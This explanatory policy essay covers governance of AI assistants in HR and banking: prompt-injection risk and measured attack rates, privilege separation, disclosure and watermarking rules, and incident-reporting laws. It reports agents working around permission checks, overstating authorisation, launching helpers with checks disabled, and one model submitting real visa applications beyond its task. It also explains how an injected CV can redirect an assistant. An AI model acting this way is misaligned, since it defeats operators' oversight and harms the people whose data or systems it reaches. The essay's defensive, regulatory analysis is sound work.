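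Even crude live monitoring can be useful. A count of answers that mentioned South Africa would probably have jumped soon after the May change, whoever had made it. The employer could count how often the assistant mentions illness or dismissal, and restore the previous version if the number doubles overnight. The employer also needs a procedure for emergencies such as ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, because the prompt is the quickest thing to change when a model misbehaves. A second person can approve the change by phone, and the full tests can follow the next morning.

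Published prompts can also help outsiders check a company's account, if the published text is the one in use. After the July failure, xAI quoted a line from the prompt that it held partly responsible. The software engineer Simon Willison found that the line was not in the published history, and recommended that xAI publish each version automatically on release instead of by hand. The same advice applies inside a company, because if an engineer copies the approved prompt into the live system by hand, the two will eventually differ.

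### Instructions and data in one channel

Even a well-tested prompt cannot guarantee that a model stays within set limits. The model receives the system prompt, the manager's request and the retrieved files as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to give the system prompt priority, but the model still handles every part the same way, by predicting what comes next. It can therefore wrongly treat text in the material it reads as instructions, a problem known as prompt injection. For example, if the assistant also screens applicants, a CV might contain a sentence meant for the software rather than the recruiter.

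The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older problem in which an attacker enters text in a web form and the database executes it as a command. Engineers solved this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never execute the data. A language model has no such separation to enforce. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and warns of a wave of breaches like those of the years around 2010 if companies add generative AI to most of their software without allowing for this risk.

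He prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that holds privileges and can be manipulated into using them for the wrong person. Marking outside text as data or training the model to ignore instructions in it makes this less likely. He is sceptical of filters for known phrases, because the phrases are easy to reword, and tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

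This argument shows that there is no guarantee, but not how often models fail. Developers now publish some figures. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's results from August 2026 for its three GPT-5.6 models. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, worked on the Sol model about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, in which the instructions arrive in an email, a web page or a file, worked 3.77% of the time on Sol (about 75 times the direct rate), 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. The indirect rate is the relevant one for the HR assistant, because it reads files and CVs all day.

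Persistence helps the attacker. VentureBeat took its figures from the system card that Anthropic released in February 2026 with its latest models. In one set of tests without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. If each attempt had been an independent 17.8% chance, eight would have been enough to reach 79%, since

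1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79.

It took up to 200 attempts, so their outcomes were far from independent. Attempts succeeded quickly in some situations and kept failing in others. A buyer can't calculate the risk from repeated attempts by compounding the single-attempt figure, and should ask the developer for both figures.

Newer models resist attacks better. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and that its less capable Sonnet 5 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6. A commentary on the next system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, notes a further improvement against indirect attacks. None of these rates measures the chance of a breach at a particular company, which depends on how many people attack it, how skilled they are and what they can get. The developers also test with different attacks and settings, so OpenAI's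 3.77% and Anthropic's 17.8% don't show which company's models are safer.

### Limiting what a deceived model can reach

If 100 of the employer's 10,000 applications a year contain an attempt at injection and 3.77% of the attempts succeed, about four will succeed each year. If the assistant can only return a score, the employer holds four unnecessary interviews, which cost €400 at the earlier figure of €100 each. If it can also open 2,000 staff files and send email, one successful injection could expose all of those files. Even with a model ten times as robust, an injection would still succeed about once every two or three years, and any of those successes could expose the files. Removing the assistant's access to the staff files would eliminate that risk.

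For this reason David C puts most weight on safeguards outside the model. He passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A job applicant has no right to open staff files or send email from the company's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while the applicant's CV is in the prompt.

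The rule makes some tasks harder because they need both kinds of data. To propose a salary for an applicant, the assistant has to compare her experience with what current staff earn. The employer can split this task into two runs. The first reads only the CV and fills in a short form with years of experience, licences and languages. Ordinary software checks that each entry has the right format. The second run reads the form and the pay data but never the CV. The form has fixed fields, like the old scoring model, but here they serve as a barrier between two uses of a language model. The form loses whatever was unusual about the applicant's career, and an instruction injected into the CV can still make the model enter 20 years of experience instead of two, so a recruiter has to compare the form with the CV before making an offer. David C credits researchers at Google and the Swiss university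 ETH with one of the first major papers on preventing injection through design.

US government guidance from October 2026 recommends similar limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the federal standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to deployers. Their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which they count as instructed. They recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and, where possible, a strict allowlist of the network addresses it may contact. Any other traffic the agent needs should pass through a monitored gateway. For the HR assistant, the allowlist might contain the personnel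 system, the calendar and the model's provider.

An allowlist doesn't block improper messages on a permitted channel, so the assistant could still put a diagnosis in the title of a calendar entry that 30 colleagues can read. The employer can use software to strip free text from calendar entries and can require a person to approve letters, though an inattentive reviewer may miss a problem. David C recommends logging the tools an assistant calls and investigating calls that fail, because an attacker will usually need several tries.

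The limits also have to hold when nobody is attacking. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes cases in which Mythos 5.1, while trying to finish a task, worked around broken permission checks or overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it launched helper agents with the checks disabled. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Permission checks therefore belong in the personnel system, where the assistant cannot alter them, because a capable model may be able to switch off checks in the software that runs it.

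### A trial with invented staff records

An employer could test most of these controls by creating files for 50 invented employees, each with a distinctive name and medical history. Managers without permission to see the files would ask questions whose answers are in them, and the employer would search both the prompt logs and the answers for the invented names. If a name appears in a prompt, the permission check has failed, even if the name isn't in the model's answer. The employer would need to test any instruction in the system prompt separately, by deliberately letting the files past the permission check, after every change to the model or the prompt. As with the bank's refusal letters, 3,000 clean results would suggest a failure rate below 0.1%.

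Measuring the effect of bans and approved tools calls for an experiment with real staff. A large company could assign some offices to a ban, some to an approved chatbot, and some to the chatbot with a scanner that warns before it blocks, then count uploads of restricted data per employee instead of per AI user. If 10% of staff uploaded such data in a month under one policy and 5% under another, about 430 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The groups would need to be larger if colleagues in the same office copy one another. Network logs would cover company computers, but the company would have to survey staff anonymously about personal phones, including those who say they never use AI.

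The most useful evidence on prompt injection would come from outside testers who ran the same attacks on each new model in the same simulated office, and reported how often the attacks worked and what they reached. An employer could then see whether a better model had made the old restrictions unnecessary. If one attempt in 100,000 still opened the staff files, a company that receives a few hundred CVs containing attacks each year might accept the risk, but a payroll provider that handles millions of documents probably would not.

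## Whether disclosure informs the people it is meant for

Even when an employer controls everything its HR assistant reads and sends, the recipient of a letter may not know that a language model wrote it. Telling the recipient is one kind of disclosure. Lawmakers also use the word for a chatbot's notice that it is a machine, a lawyer's declaration to a court, and a developer's report on its safety tests. Each disclosure has its own audience, and it informs them only if it helps them decide something. The last two rows of the table add older disclosures for comparison.

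| What someone discloses | Main audience | Decision it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| That a user is talking to a machine | The user | How far to rely on it or confide in it |
| That a text was made with AI | Readers and fact-checkers | Whether to believe the text or check it |
| That a professional used AI | A client, judge or editor | How closely to check the work |
| How a model was built, tested and instructed | Deployers, regulators and researchers | Whether to buy, restrict or investigate it |
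| Why a lender refused credit | The applicant | What to change, or whether to contest the refusal |
| A platform's main ranking criteria | Users and publishers | Which settings to choose, or how to present their work |

### Reasons for a refusal and reasons for a sentence

US law requires a lender to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit. Telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score isn't enough, and according to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. With a conventional credit model, the lender can find the reasons by comparing her with a typical successful applicant and counting the points she loses on each fact. Suppose she scores 580 and needs 620. She loses 45 points for her debts, 20 for a missed payment and 5 for a short time in her job. Paying off the debts would raise her score to 625, so she can tell from the notice what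 to do next.

The ranking criteria that the Digital Services Act makes platforms publish describe the whole system and don't explain why one post appears above another. A publisher can still learn from them that, for example, recent posts rank higher.

Neither approach works well for generated text. A 250-token letter results from 250 successive choices, each of which depends on the case file, the system prompt, the tokens already written and usually a random draw, so no short list of facts can account for them all. A bank can only answer a narrower question, such as why the letter cites the applicant's debts and not her missed payment. It could run the assistant 100 times with the debts in the file and 100 times without them. If the letter cites debts in 98 of the first runs and 3 of the second, the entry is the main cause. But if the file mentions the debts twice, deleting either mention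 alone may change nothing, and the test would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Asking the model for its reasons produces another generated text, which can be plausible without describing how the model produced the letter.

The applicant needs an accurate statement of the credit model's reasons for the refusal, not an explanation of the sentence. This becomes a serious problem if the bank also lets a language model make the credit decision, because the bank may then have no main reasons it can vouch for.

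### Telling people they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system (the company that markets it under its own name) to design any system that interacts directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). In guidelines issued on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) said the purpose is to prevent overreliance and let people "calibrate their trust".

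The word "directly" excludes many ordinary uses. Under the guidelines, these include customer service staff using AI tools to help them communicate, and AI replies that people have properly reviewed and sent themselves. The bank's refusal letters therefore need no notice, since an employee reads and sends each one. From 2 December 2027, separate rules on high-risk systems will require the bank to tell applicants that such a system helped decide on their credit. That notice will cover the score but not how the letter was written.

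The European Commission wants an AI agent that books appointments or negotiates a contract to disclose that it is artificial and also whom it is acting for. If the HR assistant emails an applicant to arrange an interview, knowing whom it is acting for is probably more useful to her, because she then knows who has to honour the agent's promises.

California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, that address problems other than wrong answers. Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argued that people can become attached to an AI even when they know it is one, and that a reminder interrupts this process. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while the interaction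 continues. According to Mondaq, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users cannot sue.

The notice required by California's SB 243 depends on who the user is. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the general rule as a duty to give notice if a reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot is human, so an adult who knows she is using a chatbot may see no notice. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the enacted text, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, requires disclosure in every case and a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable person test, and suggests that companies may want to give everyone the notice because of the risk of civil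 claims.

Nothing in either law shows that three hours is the right interval. A teenager who talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night would get the initial disclosure but never see a reminder. Operators could test the interval by randomly assigning users to reminders every hour or every three hours and comparing how long they stay, how they sleep and how lonely they feel. California will collect annual reports from July 2027, but as Bass, Berry & Sims and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describe them, the reports will cover crisis referrals and safety protocols, so they won't show which interval works better.

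### Marks that only a detector can read

Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes source code, very short sequences of characters and output that only machines will process. The Act excludes standard editing. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

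A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a layered approach that includes digitally signed metadata. The Commission promises signatories legal certainty, but the Digital Omnibus notes that such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A signatory could still be fined if its marks don't work.

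Metadata works for files, but plain text needs a watermark in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and picks one at random. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the picks it would have produced.

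A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose the key marks half of the candidates at each choice as preferred, and the watermarked model picks a preferred word 60% of the time. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will do so about 50% of the time. After *n* choices, the gap between them is 0.1*n* words and a chance fluctuation is about √*n*/2, so the watermarked text stands out by

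0.1*n* / (√*n*/2) = 0.2√*n*

standard deviations. With 25 choices this is 1, which is no evidence to speak of. It rises to 2 with 100 choices and to 4 with 400. A newspaper that tested 10,000 human-written articles and accused everyone above 2 would accuse about 230 people wrongly. With a cutoff of 4, it would probably accuse nobody.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. By the same arithmetic, if Claude makes only 50 of the 1,000 word choices in a release, the expected count of preferred words rises from 500 to 505. The chance fluctuation is about 16, so a detector would almost certainly miss the watermark. Anthropic likewise says that light proofreading may leave too little to detect. But Axios is right about translation, because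 Claude chooses every word. The watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, so a mark on a translated release doesn't show who had the ideas.

Short texts may also go unmarked. According to Uuk's summary in *The Watermarking Era* (2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, explained that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. She also said that the drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many refusal letters would be about that long.

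Even a perfect watermark does not by itself tell readers that AI was used. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply fully and a person who receives a marked image in a group chat will still learn nothing. For now, the watermark discloses AI use to investigators. Anthropic, for example, offers its text detector to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and similar bodies, along with some business customers, and plans to widen access. Social media platforms could read the marks and display a symbol, but the Commission's guidelines encourage rather than require platforms that only pass on other people's content to preserve marks and help people detect them.

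### What a visible label means

Readers get a visible label in fewer cases. A deployer must label a deepfake, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt. A deployer must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility. The review counts only if a person with relevant knowledge examines the substance or an editor exercises real control over it. A spell-check is not enough, according to the European Commission.

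The exemption for reviewed text could make the label more useful, even though it lets a newspaper publish an article that a model wrote without telling its readers. Suppose that articles by people contain a serious error 3% of the time, unreviewed AI articles 4% and reviewed AI articles 1%, and that a five-minute check catches 80% of errors. By the rule from the section on outside checks, a reader should check a human article if an error would waste more than 5/(0.8 × 0.03), or 208, minutes of her time, and an unreviewed AI article if it would waste more than 156. A label that only separated AI from human writing would therefore change her decision only when an error would waste between 156 and 208 minutes. The threshold for a reviewed AI article is 625 minutes, so a label that separated unreviewed from reviewed AI articles would change her decision far more often, whenever an error would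 waste between 156 and 625 minutes.

Few readers will know that the label means no editor checked the text, because the law requires the publisher to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated it. A label reading "written by AI and not checked by an editor" would be as short and would give them the information they need.

### Trust, belief and checking

Experiments on labels measure at least three different effects, and the results for one don't carry over to the others. The best-known evidence on trust comes from Schilke and Reimann's 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, summarised for general readers in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025). Participants judged professionals, companies or job applicants who either disclosed their use of AI or didn't. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students'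 trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Disclosing AI use in advertisements lowered investors' trust in firms by 18%, and disclosure by graphic designers lowered clients' trust in them by 20%.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that neither softer wording nor making disclosure mandatory prevented the effect, which persisted when people already knew about the AI use. They attribute it to a loss of legitimacy (the sense that someone is working in the proper way). According to the abstract, a pooled analysis of their experiments found that the effect was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

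This doesn't show that disclosure misinforms anyone. If a professor grades less well with AI, students should trust him less. Judging whether the 16% was too much or too little would require comparing the grades with those of other examiners, not just measuring trust. It's also unclear whether a longer explanation would help. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers know little about how the level of detail in a disclosure affects news readers.

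Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

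The two results are compatible, since a client can think less of a designer who used AI and still find the brochure convincing. A regulator who wants labels to protect voters from persuasion therefore can't rely on evidence that labels reduce trust. Labels may still give voters information they want about who is addressing them.

Getting readers to check claims is the effect of disclosure that would prevent most errors, but it has the least evidence. The disclaimers discussed earlier generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. A publisher could test this by assigning readers to no label, a plain AI label, or a label that also says no editor has checked the text and links to the main source. Half the articles would contain a planted error, which the publisher would correct as soon as each reader finished. The publisher would record trust, belief in the false and true claims, and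 whether readers opened the source. It would need about 680 readers in each group to detect a rise in checking from 10% to 15%. A good label would lower belief in the false claims without changing belief in the true ones.

### Professionals who have a reason to stay silent

A declaration to a court or journal has an expert audience. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals to require authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. Court rules vary by jurisdiction and type of document, as described in the section on governing each use.

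A declaration of AI use helps a judge decide which briefs to check, as long as few lawyers make one. If her clerk has time to check 20 briefs out of 100 and 20 declare AI use, the clerk can check those. If 80 do, the declarations barely narrow the choice. Judge Arteaga's rule in Pennsylvania will remain useful for longer because it also requires lawyers to identify the passages that AI wrote.

The trust penalty gives professionals a reason not to comply. Let *D* be the trust that someone loses by declaring AI use, *E* the loss if others discover it later, and *q* the chance of discovery. Staying silent costs less on average when *qE* < *D*, or

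*q* < *D*/*E*.

The University of Arizona reports Schilke and Reimann's finding that being found to have used AI damages trust more than disclosing it does. If discovery does one and a half times as much damage as disclosure, people still lose less trust on average by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. This may help explain why so many employees in the Melbourne survey hid their use of AI. A voluntary disclosure rule will therefore tend to penalise the people who were honest anyway.

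Watermarks raise *q*, which may be their main benefit for this kind of disclosure. A university with access to a detector can test a long essay, but it should treat a match as a reason to ask questions, because a student who used a model to translate her own work would also get one. Someone determined to hide AI use can rewrite the text completely or use a model without a watermark. Article 50 does not exempt open-source systems, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the watermark out.

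Companies had a similar reason not to disclose. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped its watermarking plans after a survey in which almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark. A law that binds every provider removes much of the risk of losing users, since they can't avoid the mark by moving to a large competitor.

### What developers publish about their models

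Few members of the public will read how a developer trained and tested a model, so they depend on others who can use this information on their behalf. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they publish. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, since the 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14, so companies with very low scores are choosing not to publish more. The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models.

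System cards, the reports that developers publish when they release a model, don't fill these gaps. They mostly describe tests of capability and safety, and the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to include. A card describes a model at release, so it can't cover later updates or the failures that customers find. It also can't show a bank's customer how the bank has instructed its assistant.

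The information that system cards do contain can be valuable to the right reader. Anthropic published figures on repeated attempts at prompt injection in a system card, and a company needs to know them when deciding whether to connect a model to its email. The same card would mean little to the employee whose records are at stake, and she relies on the company to read it.

Appel draws lessons from social networks, which tried brief explanations such as "Why am I seeing this ad?", oversight boards and data access for researchers. The access programmes were helpful but imperfect. Appel recommends that AI companies give researchers good documentation, stable access, the right to publish and legal protection. Outsiders could then test the claims in a system card, which longer disclosures alone wouldn't allow.

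### Who has to act on the information

Critics object that disclosure leaves users to protect themselves. A company that warns customers its chatbot can be wrong may feel less pressure to make it more accurate, and each customer must then decide what to check. More labels could make this worse. Meta signed the EU code but warned, in a statement reported by PPC Land, against a growing array of labels "overwhelming people". Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but the experiments on disclaimers give its warning some support.

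Defenders reply that people other than the user can act on a disclosure. The watermark lets a fact-checker trace a batch of fake news reports, and a system card lets a journalist compare a company's claims with its results. This reply is convincing for marks and system cards, whose main readers are professionals. It is less convincing for the chatbot notice, because few outsiders would need one to know that ChatGPT is a machine. The case for that notice depends on its effect on users, and the hope in the guidelines that it will help them calibrate their trust has not yet been well tested.

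The reply also assumes that investigators have the access and authority to follow up. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that even an evaluator inside a company may be unable to pass on its evidence. To measure how much the published material achieves, regulators and newsrooms could record each case in which a system card or watermark led them to a fault, what the company then changed, and whether they would have found the fault anyway. They could also test watermark detectors on 1,000 texts of known origin, including translations, lightly edited drafts and letters under 150 words. If the detectors missed most of the short machine-written letters, fact-checkers would know not to treat a clean result on a short letter as evidence that a person wrote it.

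## Which events must be reported, to whom and how fast

An incident report discloses an incident to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator who can question the developer or warn other companies that use the same model. No US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Three US states, the EU and China have reporting laws that apply to AI, but they cover quite different events.

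### Seven choices behind a reporting rule

Wei and Heim (2025) break a reporting system down into seven choices in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They studied nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table applies their framework to the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

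| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Some of each |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, outsiders, governments | Developers must and the public may, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Harm, with one exception for deception |
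| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for frontier models, voluntary for others |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Known to the state, but the report is exempt from public records requests |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The state may pass reports to other agencies and publishes a yearly summary |

The employer's HR assistant illustrates the four stages of risk. Its ability to email anyone is a hazard, which becomes a situation when the assistant reads a CV from a stranger. A hidden instruction in the CV might then make the assistant draft an email containing staff records. If a filter blocks the email, the event is a near miss. If the email goes out, the event has caused harm.

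Reporting systems often need opposite designs for learning and for accountability. Engineers learn most from candid reports, but people are less candid with an agency that can fine them. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest running a separate system for each. In US aviation, for example, a pilot can report her own mistake in confidence to NASA, which has no power over her licence, while enforcement stays with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) make a related distinction between the continuous exchange of safety knowledge and a formal notice to a designated authority.

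The other industries also collect reports from several kinds of witnesses. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. Knowledge of a chatbot's failures is just as scattered. A patient may know that she was hurt and her doctor may know why, but only the developer might know what the model told other people who asked the same question.

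The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees, while MedWatch, the US system for medicines, has different forms within one system. A single system would probably suit chatbot users better, because someone harmed by an answer is unlikely to know which office is responsible. Volunteers already run public databases of AI incidents, but Wei and Heim find that these often lack the information engineers need to prevent a repeat.

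### The binding rules compared

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the EU. California's mandate took effect in January 2026.

| Rule | In force | Events to report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Injury or death after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; some deception by a model | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
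| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
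| EU AI Act, Article 73 | With the high-risk rules, from December 2027 for most listed uses | The same harms, without the code's addition | Provider of a high-risk system to the national market surveillance authority | 2 days for infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Illegal content, and users' illegal activity | Service provider to the relevant authorities | No fixed number of days |
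| China, cybersecurity incident rules | November 2025 | Larger incidents, such as a leak of personal data on over a million people | Network operator to the provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. MultiState found its definitions and duties nearly identical to those in the California and New York laws, so the Illinois law should cover much the same events.

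These state definitions are narrow. SB 53 requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. A catastrophe has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A developer must report a harmless event only if the model used deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

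New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says both states define catastrophic risk the same way, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a nearly identical rule on deception. The main difference is the reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists among the marked departures from California's law.

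A California report needs to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. That is enough to alert an official, but too little for another developer to learn how to avoid the same failure. Under the rules, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. From January 2027, it must also produce an anonymised yearly summary. Because there are so few frontier developers, a summary detailed enough to help engineers could identify the company.

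California may also let developers follow a federal standard instead, including a guidance document, if the standard's reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option breaks state law if it falls short of the federal standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding in California on developers that opt in. New York has a similar option, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

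The EU's list of harms is much broader and includes harm that AI causes indirectly. In draft guidance on Article 73 from September 2025, the European Commission gave the example of a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. Developers that sign the code of practice must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve an incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

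China has the shortest deadline, but it applies to cybersecurity incidents in general, not specifically to AI. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend that Chinese regulators require developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies. They argue these policies would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of the country's existing emergency framework.

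### Control incidents and near misses

The October 2026 guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA covers many of the harmless events that the state laws leave out. It defines a control incident as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The agent may be in development, under evaluation or in use, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

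Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, illustrates the definition with an Anthropic model that had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model had gone beyond its task, but this was not a conventional cybersecurity incident, because nobody had hacked the model and the department said nobody had compromised its systems.

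A press release about the guidance describes control incidents slightly differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA, 2026). A developer who read only the release might not count an agent switching off a monitor inside a sealed test as a control incident, though the guidance would.

The last three of the ten recommended practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want developers to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents and to score each incident's severity. They list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies may still rate the same event differently.

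The White House had made a stricter demand a week earlier. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, told companies they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". The statement didn't define an incident or specify a penalty. Hoefer reports that the task force has since put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process.

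### Three invented events

Three examples make the differences clearer. First, a chatbot tells a user that two of her medicines are safe to combine, and she takes both and spends a week in hospital. Second, a software fault at the chatbot's developer lets strangers read the chats of two million people. Third, an agent in a test finds a gap in its restricted network and visits a public website against instructions. A monitor stops it within seconds, and it does no damage.

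| Rule | False medical answer | Leaked chats | Agent in a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Only if it deceived the developer and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Probably, within 15 days | Probably not, unless the model caused the leak | Doubtful |
| EU, Article 73 | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system | Only if the chatbot is a high-risk system | No |
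| China | Only if the answer is illegal content | Yes, within 4 hours | No |
| US federal practices | No | No | Yes, but voluntary |
| Laws on data breaches | No | Usually | No |

The medical answer is the most ordinary of these events, but it injured only one person, so none of the three state AI laws requires a report. The federal guidance doesn't cover it either, since the chatbot answered a question and broke no limit on its task. The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report, but a developer covered by Article 55 could report the injury only if it learned of it, and a hospital that treats the woman may never ask where she got the advice. If the chatbot were a medical device, Article 73 would leave the injury to the separate reporting rules for devices.

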